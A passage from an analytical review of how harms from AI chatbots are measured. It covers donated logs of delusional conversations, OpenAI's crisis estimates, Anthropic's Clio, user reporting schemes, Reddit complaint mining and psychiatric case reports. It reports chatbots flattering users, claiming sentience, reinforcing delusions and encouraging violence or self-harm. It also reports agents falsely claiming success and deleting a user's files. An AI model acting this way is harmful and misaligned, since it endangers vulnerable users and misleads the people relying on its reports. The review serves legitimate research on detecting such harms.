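By these labels, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages. (The figure in the introduction is more than 80 per cent.) They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their own messages. These figures are averages across participants, which is sensible because one person supplied nearly a third of all the messages.

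Every log also contained at least one romantic message. Moore and colleagues report that 15 participants expressed romantic interest, which matches the number who did so at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

The researchers also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, and more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The calculation compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. If a message at the halfway point has twice as much conversation after it, the whole conversation is twice as long. The result therefore shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. This could be because such messages keep people talking,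 or because people who are already attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

### Suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

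The chatbot's responses to violent messages looked worse. It discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 per cent, though elsewhere the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, perhaps because of a copying error. In one exchange, a man said he would kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her.

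These percentages are based on very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The researchers also checked the users' messages much more thoroughly than the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, people agreed with Gemini's label on only 3 of the 10 replies it had marked as encouraging violence, and on 3 of the 10 it had marked as encouraging self-harm. The true shares could therefore be well below a third and a tenth. The labels may be more reliable when the chatbot is answering an explicit threat, but nobody has tested that separately.

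### How good the labels are

The team's validation sample had 560 messages, 20 for each code, of which ten had been flagged by Gemini and ten were chosen at random. Three people judged each message. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9 per cent of the time, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.566. Agreement among the three people was 0.613, on a version of kappa for more than two judges. People find the task hard, and the model did almost as well as another person might have.

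The random half of the sample, 280 messages, is more useful for judging the rates. In that half, Gemini applied the code in question 49 times and the human majority applied it 25 times. This suggests the published rates are too high on average, possibly by a factor of two.

How often people upheld the labels varied widely by code, though. They upheld 13 of the 14 sampled labels for claims of sentience, so the 21.2 per cent figure looks fairly reliable. They upheld only 4 of 13 for grand significance, so I would not rely much on the 37.5 per cent figure.

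 The paper itself recommends using the tool only for broad statistics, or to find messages for people to read.

### The missing comparison group

The study had no comparison group, which is a larger problem than any errors in its labels. All 19 participants had reported harm, and the researchers had removed logs without delusions. If GPT-4o was sycophantic in 70 per cent of its messages to all users, sycophancy alone cannot explain why these people came to harm and millions of others apparently did not.

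One remedy is a case-control study, which compares people who came to harm with similar people who did not. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience at least five times. Suppose researchers found 19 equally heavy users who had come to no harm, and the chatbot had done the same with 9 of them. The odds of such claims would be 18 to 1 in the first group and 9 to 10 in the second:

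odds ratio = (18/1) / (9/10) = 20.

That would be a strong association. If the number in the second group were also 18, the ratio would be 1 and the claims would not distinguish the groups. Moore and colleagues have the number for only the first group.

Even a comparison group would not establish what caused the harm. Someone who is becoming unwell may steer a chatbot towards talk of sentience, and the chatbot may then make their condition worse. The logs can show the order of the messages, but not what the person was like before the first one or what else was going on in their life. The researchers had no medical records for the participants, and they state that their results are correlations.

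### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI can examine data from all ChatGPT users, and in October 2025 it estimated what share of them show signs of a crisis in a given week. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
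| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The 560,000 people OpenAI counted had sent ChatGPT messages that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever their reason for using it. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly describes them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

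The estimates depend on software that detects rare events, and OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that they may change materially. Wrongly flagging 7 users in every 10,000 would produce the 0.07 per cent figure even if there were no real cases, while missing real cases would make the figure too low. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are a problem but doesn't publish the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimate.

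These figures also don't measure harm from ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI offers no comparison with people who don't use its product. How ChatGPT answered these users matters more for assessing harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in mental health conversations by 65 per cent in real use, but it does not give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 30 per cent to 10.5 per cent, or from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. The company gives absolute scores only for deliberately difficult test conversations, where compliance rose from 27 to 92 per cent.

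The two sources are hard to check against each other. The 69 suicidal messages in the donated logs are under 0.02 per cent of the total, which is lower than OpenAI's 0.05 per cent for ChatGPT as a whole. The gap is not evidence that people in delusional spirals are less suicidal than the average user, because OpenAI included implicit signs, while the Stanford team counted only explicit statements and included the chatbot's own messages in its total.

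### What Anthropic's Clio can find

Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations with Claude, starts with fewer fixed categories. A language model summarises each conversation, and the software groups similar summaries. The model then gives each group a title and arranges the groups under broader headings (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Staff can browse the results without reading anyone's chats.

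To protect users, the model leaves private details out of its summaries, and Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts. A final check removes any group description that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract such information anyway.

Clio put 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations, whose topics the researchers already knew, in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. One run revealed a network of accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

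A tool that looks for patterns across many conversations is poorly suited to finding a harm that affects a handful of people. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts, but the public sees only the filtered version. One of the published groups covers dreams, consciousness and altered states. It could include both philosophy students and people losing touch with reality, and readers cannot distinguish them by the title.

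Anthropic also decides what to release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives AI companies a reason to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public.

### Why donors cannot supply the missing rate

It might seem that researchers could get their own rate by collecting more logs. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on one of the larger collections, with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After leaving out very short histories, among others, it analysed 1,057 people. If OpenAI's 0.07 per cent applied to them, fewer than one would show signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week:

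1,057 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7.

Full histories cover many weeks, so they would contain more cases, but still not many. To estimate such a low weekly rate to within about 20 per cent, researchers would need around 100 cases, and therefore about 143,000 donors.

Those donors would also have to resemble other users. Suppose 1 per cent of users had come to harm, and that half of them would donate their logs, compared with one in twenty of everyone else. The share of harmed people among the donors would be

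(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9 per cent.

The collection would overstate the problem ninefold. If harmed people were more reluctant than others to donate, perhaps out of shame, it would understate the problem. Nobody outside the company knows which is true, so it made sense for the Stanford team to look for harmed people directly and not try to estimate a rate.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases could supply part of the missing comparison group. Outsiders would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations to check a company's rate of harmful conversations, because records selected by the company's own detector would leave out any it missed.

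### Can anyone but the user audit a personalised chatbot?

Some researchers think that real conversations will become indispensable for finding harms as chatbots adapt to each user. Cha (2026) argues this in an August position paper, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*. Unlike a recommender system, which chooses from existing items, a personalised chatbot can change its tone, assumptions and advice for each person. An auditor with a new account therefore tests a version that no regular user has.

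Cha also objects that auditors tend to define harm for broad groups, although two people in the same group may read the same answer quite differently. Auditors also tend to test only once, although people's views change. Someone may at first enjoy getting recipes from their own culture and later feel that the chatbot is stereotyping them.

Cha does not think companies can solve this by personalising more accurately. People who are well served by the default answers would have little to correct, while others would have to keep explaining what was wrong, revealing more about themselves each time. Cha would instead let users mark harmful moments during a conversation and, if they wish, say why. They could also adopt, reject or amend descriptions written by other users, so nobody has to explain everything from scratch.

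Cha's argument is persuasive about harms that depend on how a person takes an answer. The slightly stronger claim that only real users can audit these systems would go too far. Researchers who ran AI agents on X could isolate the effect of a user's stated age, which they could not have done with real users, whose habits vary with their age. The matched accounts on TikTok also uncovered profiling that a child would have had trouble noticing.

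Cha limits the argument to harms that users can recognise and report, which excludes some of the worst ones. Many of the 19 people in the Stanford study were delighted with their chatbots at the time, and told the chatbots they loved them or thanked them for help with a great discovery. They probably would not have used a button for reporting harm until their delusions ended, and it would not have helped the participant who died.

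The older projects had the same practical problems. Only about 4 per cent of the people who installed RegretsReporter ever reported a video, and reporting a video took far less effort than explaining why an answer hurt. Donating a full history takes little effort once someone has agreed, but it exposes much more, and the people whose records would be most useful to researchers often have the most reason to keep them private. Cha accepts that marginalised users may not trust a large company with such reports, and that the company could ignore the reports it receives.

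Donated histories could still make artificial tests more realistic. With the donor's permission, researchers could take a real conversation and ask the chatbot the donor's last question many times, with and without the earlier messages. A consistent difference would show that the earlier messages had changed the answer. The researchers would probably have to use the API rather than the product itself, and the company may have retired the model that the donor was talking to.

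## Reports from many users, and when they amount to evidence

In 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. Zoom had erased the colleague from a video call because its software failed to recognise his face. Twitter cropped the picture so that only Madland was visible. Other users posted their own test pictures and confirmed or disputed each other's results. Twitter said it had tested the cropping software for bias before using it.

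In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe everyday auditing, in which people find and investigate a system's faults through their ordinary use of it. Someone notices a problem and tells others, and together they think up explanations and test them. Some audits end with the company fixing the fault, but others stop long before that. Small business owners did something similar when they suspected Yelp's review filter of penalising firms that didn't buy advertising. Users in everyday audits decide what to try, unlike in the crowdsourced audits that Sandvig and colleagues favoured, where researchers assign the tasks.

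Users can catch problems that a careful company misses. Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. The team learned only after launch that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

Shen and colleagues chose well-known cases, so their study can't show how often users' suspicions are right. Public testing can also mislead when people share only the striking results, however many users take part. Suppose 1,000 people each try one picture containing a white face and a Black face, and the software picks between them at random. About 500 will see it choose the white face, and a thread of those 500 screenshots would look like strong evidence of bias. To tell bias from chance, someone also has to collect the results that users didn't think were worth posting.

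DeVos and colleagues (2022) ran behavioural studies of people looking for harmful algorithmic behaviour. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that users' strategies depended heavily on their own experience of social bias. This experience helps them look where a professional might not, but it also means what gets tested depends on who takes part. Some participants were unsure whether a result counted as harmful when they didn't know what other people had seen.

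Lam and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool that helps users find possible bias and report it to the people who can act on it. Such research has revealed clusters of shared problems, some previously unknown, and real disagreement between users. A simple vote is a poor way to settle that disagreement. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. The practitioners warned that going with the majority could hide the bias an audit was looking for. If a system insults a tenth of its users and they all object, the other 90 per cent may still see nothing wrong.

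### Collecting reports on purpose

Dai and colleagues propose a more organised version, aggregated individual reporting, which collects many reports about one system and analyses them together to judge it. A scheme has a system to evaluate, an affected population whose members may report, and an administrator who runs it. The affected population can be wider than the users. For ChatGPT it might include users' families, and for an AI scribe, patients as well as doctors.

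People report specific experiences with a system. The administrator combines the reports as they arrive to work out how the system behaves, and acts if a serious enough pattern emerges. For example, a doctor can correct a single wrong dose in an AI scribe's notes. But if many reports show that the scribe makes mistakes when patients take medicines on a schedule, the hospital can warn all its doctors and press the supplier for a fix. A nonprofit administrator can't change the product, but it can report the pattern to the press or go to court over it.

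Flaw disclosure programmes also take individual reports, but they mostly aim to fix faults one at a time. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that both collects individual reports about an AI system and analyses them together.

Two American databases show how much the second step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks and other financial companies and passes each one to the company concerned, which must respond. The scheme was designed to handle complaints individually, and a customer may well get an answer this way. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from studying the complaints together, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them.

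Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to find patterns in reports of health problems after vaccination. One report of heart inflammation proves little, since people also get heart inflammation for other reasons. The agencies look for problems that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate. A voluntary scheme for chatbots would lack two advantages that VAERS has: manufacturers and health professionals have to report certain events, and the government knows roughly how many people of each age and sex have had each vaccine.

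### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

A group can file more than its share of reports because the system harms it more, or because its members are readier to complain. For any two groups,

relative report rate = relative harm rate × relative willingness to report.

"Willingness" here means the number of reports filed for each person harmed. It therefore includes mistaken reports from people who came to no harm.

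Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of a chatbot's users and files 40 per cent of the reports. With 1,000 users and 100 reports, 200 people in the group filed 40 reports, or 20 per 100 people. The other 800 users filed 60, or 7.5 per 100. The group reports 20/7.5, or 2.67, times as often as everyone else. If its members are at most 1.5 times as willing to report, then

relative harm rate ≥ 2.67 / 1.5 ≈ 1.78.

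The system harms the group at least 1.78 times as often as other users. Willingness to complain could explain the whole difference in reports only if the group were 2.67 times as willing to report. We can't tell from the reports whether it is, but they make clear what the two sides need to argue about.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a group with the average for all users, including the group itself. In the example, the group's share of reports is twice its share of users (40/20). If the group is at most 1.5 times as willing to report as the average user, its harm rate is at least 1.33 times the average (2/1.5). Both calculations are correct, but readers need to know which comparison a figure refers to.

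Neither the number of reports nor the ratio shows the actual rate of harm. The 40 reports could come from everyone who was harmed or from only a small fraction of them, and the ratio would be the same in both cases if everyone were equally reluctant to report.

### Checking after every report

A small number of reports can also mislead. If the group had filed 4 of only 10 reports, chance alone would produce a share at least that high about one time in eight. The usual remedy is to wait for a fixed number of reports and then run a statistical test. But reports arrive one by one, and waiting for a thousand of them would delay action on any harm the early ones reveal.

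Checking an ordinary statistical test repeatedly makes false alarms much more likely. A test designed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time will give one about 19 per cent of the time if it is checked ten times at even intervals, and is certain to give one eventually if the checking never stops.

Dai and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which an analyst can check after every report. The version that did best in their experiments works like a series of bets. Take the same group, with 20 per cent of users, and allow for its being 1.5 times as willing to report as average. Willingness alone could then explain up to 30 per cent of the reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the group's true share is higher. After each report,

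new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(x − 0.3)),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.35, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85.

If the group's true share is exactly 30 per cent, the game is fair, because 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1. If the share is lower, the analyst loses money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts with £1 in such a game has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching £10, however long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore check the stake after every report and raise the alarm at £10, with a false-alarm risk of no more than 10 per cent over the life of the scheme. If the group's true share is 40 per cent, the stake will typically reach £10 after about 100 reports. In the published version, the analyst adjusts λ using only the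 reports already received.

Testing several groups at once makes it more likely that at least one will reach the target by chance, so the target has to rise. With 29 groups it would be £290. The stake compounds, though, so reaching £290 in this example takes only about 250 reports.

The test requires analysts to know what share of users belongs to each group and to define the groups beforehand. In its basic form, it also assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, though Dai and colleagues say this can be relaxed. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the claim that a group files too many reports. Inferring harm from those reports still depends on the assumption about willingness to report. If a system harms two groups equally badly, the test will usually find the larger one first.

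### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, a kind of heart inflammation, after Covid-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis among young men. The researchers ran their tests on the VAERS reports in the order the reports arrived and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex.

With the threshold set at twice a group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. A quicker test, with only an approximate guarantee, flagged the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst-affected group.

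The method might not have discovered the problem in March. The researchers knew to look at myocarditis, while an analyst at the time would have faced a long list of possible side effects. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' case reports could have pointed the analyst to the right one. The analyst could also have tested every side effect on the list. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, watching 1,000 side effects in 29 groups would raise the target from £290 to £290,000, and the number of reports needed from about 250 to about 560. Waiting for the extra reports might be acceptable for a common side effect but not for a rare one.

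The second trial used real mortgage applications from 2019 but made-up reports. The Markup, a news site, had earlier found racial disparities in who got a loan. Dai and colleagues counted someone as harmed if they were refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Because they had the full data, they could check whether the groups they flagged had suffered more harm.

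The simulations covered three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful one, rejected applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the least helpful one, the applicants in the worst financial trouble complained most, although their refusals did not count as the harm. At the lowest threshold, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group under the most helpful pattern and 403 under the least helpful, but the group flagged under the least helpful pattern was slightly less badly affected. Across all settings, the first group the betting test flagged had, on average, suffered the harm at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate.

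The result is encouraging, but the simulation made the task easier by including only reports from people who had actually been refused a loan. It included no false reports or organised campaigns.

A higher threshold makes the conclusion stronger but can require far more reports. When the researchers raised it from 1.2 to 1.8 times a group's share of applicants, the average number of reports needed under the most helpful pattern rose from 638 to 16,425.

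### An alarm from Reddit

The same kind of test can track what people write about. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied it to 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used software to group the posts by subject and tested whether posts about using ChatGPT for therapy were becoming more common.

These posts rose from 0.7 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025, and the growth began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A test running at the time could have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o drew wide public attention to the model's behaviour.

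Dai and colleagues say the alarm came months before OpenAI or the public seemed aware of the psychological effects. This is a little too strong, since OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, and a Washington Post article on AI therapy that the paper cites is dated four days before the alarm. However, the posts could have provided evidence that the use was growing, which a news story built on a few personal accounts could not.

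The alarm also reflected use of ChatGPT for therapy rather than harm from it. A fifth of the posts about therapy told a personal story of ChatGPT helping, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. And the researchers picked therapy in hindsight. When they used the subject groups their software had found in March 2023, the test never raised an alarm, because the therapy group was too poorly defined. An analyst needs a good description of a problem before a test like this can detect its growth.

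The forum also shows how hard it is to interpret a topic's share of complaints. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5 per cent of the complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI had estimated that such subjects made up about 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much the change affected these users. That seems likely, but people attached to a chatbot may also be much more inclined to post about it, and nobody has measured by how much.

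### Sorting half a million complaints

A reporting scheme works only if people know about it and bother to use it. The alternative is to gather what they already post. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. One of Google's Gemini models picked out 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model then summarised each post, drew up a list of harms from the summaries without being given an existing list, and sorted the posts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

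The 575,000 posts include fears as well as things that had happened, so their number is not a count of deployment harms. The largest category, at 45 per cent of posts, was user frustration, much of it about routine annoyances. Errors and made-up answers accounted for 16 per cent and psychological distress for 14 per cent. A post could fall into several categories.

To check the first step, two researchers reviewed 100 posts, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed with 35 of the 50 flags, a precision of 70 per cent. If that held throughout, about 400,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts concerned harm from AI. The model missed one relevant post among the 50 it had not flagged, so it found 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, which gives the published recall of 97 per cent. But in the full collection, unflagged posts outnumbered flagged ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of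 those was also relevant, the model missed roughly 100,000 posts and its true recall was nearer 80 per cent. However, as in the Delft study of Grok, that estimate rests on a single missed case.

The sorting was harder to judge. Two reviewers accepted 89 per cent of the category labels on a sample of 60 posts, but they initially agreed with each other on only 72 per cent of the posts. Part of the error therefore comes from the task, because many posts are vague enough to fit more than one category.

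The list is more useful than the totals. Rowe and colleagues compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from published research. Their list fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 kinds of risk and partly covered eight. It missed three, including the concentration of power, which people seldom describe as something that happened to them. It also contained harms that the repository lacked or treated only in general terms. Gig workers complained about pay algorithms they found unpredictable and manipulative. Office workers described managers who ordered them to use AI tools and left them to fix the results.

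Other posts described AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another user's agent repeatedly said that a system was connected and working, though the agent had never set it up. Posts about such failures rose steeply in early 2026, as agents came into wider use. False claims of success are especially troublesome for any reporting scheme, because users who believe them see nothing to report.

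About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. The researchers say that such effects appeared in their data within days, while revising an expert list can take months or years.

This shows that the method could be fast, but the researchers ran it after the events, on data that ended in June 2026, and published in October. They did not compare the date of any signal with when journalists or an incident database first recorded the same harm. The August peak would have been hard to miss anyway, since the backlash led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for a while. A better trial would run the software live and record each warning before anyone knew whether it mattered.

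Some of the growth over the 18 months may come from how Rowe and colleagues chose their 1,000 forums. They selected them by the share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This made them more likely to include forums where the subject had recently become common than forums where it had faded. Selecting forums by their share of such posts in the first two months, or over the whole period, would show how much this choice affected the growth figures.

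### Complaints that travel, and complaints that lie

Likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough tally of complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o, and Dai and colleagues think this may help explain why OpenAI acted so decisively. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. These were long personal stories with no single shocking reply to share. OpenAI didn't publish its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis until that October.

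The two problems also differed in how easy they were to fix, since OpenAI could reverse an update but had no quick remedy for the delusions. Still, a reporting form would reduce the bias towards faults that make good screenshots, because a dull report counts as much as a funny one. It wouldn't remove the bias entirely, since a viral post can also send thousands of people to the form.

Coordinated reports are a more direct threat. In the betting example, a few friends could file eight reports in a row from the same group in an afternoon, which would raise the stake from £1 to £11 and set off the alarm. The guarantee doesn't hold here because it assumes independent reports, and eight coordinated reports are closer to one report than to eight. A company could do the opposite by arranging many reports from other groups, which would lower the stake.

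Administrators can limit each account to one report, ask for the chat transcript and investigate a random sample of reports. They can also look at timing, since a real fault in a widely used product should produce reports from people with no connection to one another. A sudden burst of reports doesn't prove fraud, because a bad update can also cause one. Every check can also discourage genuine reports. For example, a person who would report a chatbot's advice about an abusive partner may not want to hand over the transcript.

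### People who do not report

The people a system harms most may also not report the harm, because they don't know the reporting scheme exists or find it too much trouble to use. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and both Reddit studies acknowledge that these users don't represent the public as a whole.

Underreporting can hide a large disparity in harm. Suppose a system harms members of one group at twice the rate of other users, but they are only a third as likely to report a harm. By the formula, their relative report rate is 2 × 1/3, or 0.67. If they are 20 per cent of users, they will file only about 14 per cent of the reports. A test for groups with too many reports would not flag them however long it ran, and an administrator who looked only at the totals might conclude that the system treated them unusually well.

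An alarm can be good evidence of unequal harm if the assumption about willingness to report is reasonable, but the lack of an alarm is hardly evidence at all. To do better, the administrator needs information from outside the scheme. They could survey randomly chosen users about whether they had suffered a particular harm and whether they had reported it, which would give a direct estimate of each group's willingness to report. A developer could recruit such a sample easily, while an outsider would find it harder but not impossible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

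A survey still can't count harms that people do not recognise at the time, such as many of the delusions in the Stanford study. This is a good reason to let users' families report harms too, since in the worst cases a relative may be the only person who can.

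## Case reports from clinics, newsrooms and courts, and the databases that collect them

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He has since heard from many chatbot users and especially their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He later proposed three lines of research, beginning with case reports, in which clinicians describe patients whose delusions began or got worse while they used a chatbot.

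### What a single case can show

One good case proves that a harm exists, and it can also show the order of events in detail, so testers know what kind of conversation to try.

Case reports often come first because a doctor with one patient, or a reporter with one family, can write one without a sample, the company's logs or a theory about what to look for. Researchers who design persona tests need at least the theory, and they often get it from a case.

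Cause is harder to establish. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, that would be 160,000 people a year. Newspapers could publish hundreds of true stories about people who became psychotic while using ChatGPT, even if it had harmed none of them. A persuasive case needs details that coincidence would not explain, such as a transcript in which a delusion grows in response to the chatbot's replies.

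### From Reddit to the courts

Chatbot delusions came to public notice through online posts and then the press. In spring 2025 Reddit users were describing relatives with spiritual delusions, and on 4 May Rolling Stone ran an article about people losing loved ones to such delusions. The New York Times published an investigation on 13 June, and two weeks later Futurism reported that some people had been jailed or involuntarily committed to psychiatric hospitals. By 8 August the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had published three more articles. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, cite these six articles as the documented accounts available when they wrote up their own patient.

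Some reporters also obtained transcripts. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had told a 56-year-old man in Connecticut he was right to feel watched. According to *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, read the chats and recognised a typical course of psychosis. Reporters seldom have a full medical history, however. Some of the people in the news articles supposedly had no earlier psychiatric problems, but Pierre and colleagues warn that only a careful clinical interview would reveal undiagnosed illness, drug use or lack of sleep.

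In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. OpenAI then published estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis, and said it had improved GPT-5's answers to them. In November seven more lawsuits followed, alleging psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Pierre and colleagues' case report came out at the end of the year, after the lawsuits. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls it probably the first clinically described case in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o the following February. The order of events does not show which of these pressures, if any, led OpenAI to make these changes.

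### One patient and her transcripts

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no history of psychosis or mania. She took a prescription stimulant and started using GPT-4o after losing much sleep on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. While using the chatbot through another sleepless night, she became convinced that he had left a digital version of himself for her to find.

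One woman's doctors could read her chats with ChatGPT, which had warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her that she wasn't crazy and added, "You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him. A grader who checked only whether ChatGPT had given a warning would have passed this conversation.

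Her delusions cleared up on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep again while travelling, she relapsed. Drug-safety researchers look for this pattern, in which a symptom disappears when an exposure stops and returns when it resumes. But her medication and sleep had changed along with her chatbot use, so we can't tell from the relapse which of them mattered.

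By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this is evidence against the chatbot being a cause, but they conclude from the earlier transcripts that it clearly helped her first delusions form. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. These views are compatible, and the transcripts make it hard to dismiss the idea that ChatGPT contributed.

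Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose illness they attribute to drugs. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Contradicting medical advice could harm a patient even if the chatbot played no part in starting the illness.

Pierre and colleagues also mention an earlier patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. That case is easier to explain because bromide poisoning can cause psychosis, whereas most delusions can't be traced to a substance. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

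### Searching ten million notes

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2025), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the psychiatric services in one Danish region. The search covered 10,712,856 clinical notes written about 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings that ChatGPT suggested when they asked it.

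The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from using a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as seeking company or learning about their condition, and 20 who used chatbots for practical tasks.

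The 0.07 per cent figure (38 of 53,974) is not a rate of harm, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. A case was counted only if chatbot use came up, a clinician wrote it down, and the note contained one of the search terms. The search would have missed a note that named only Gemini. Notes mentioned chatbots more often over time, but Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that this was probably partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. The researchers also stress that the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused harm, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without one.

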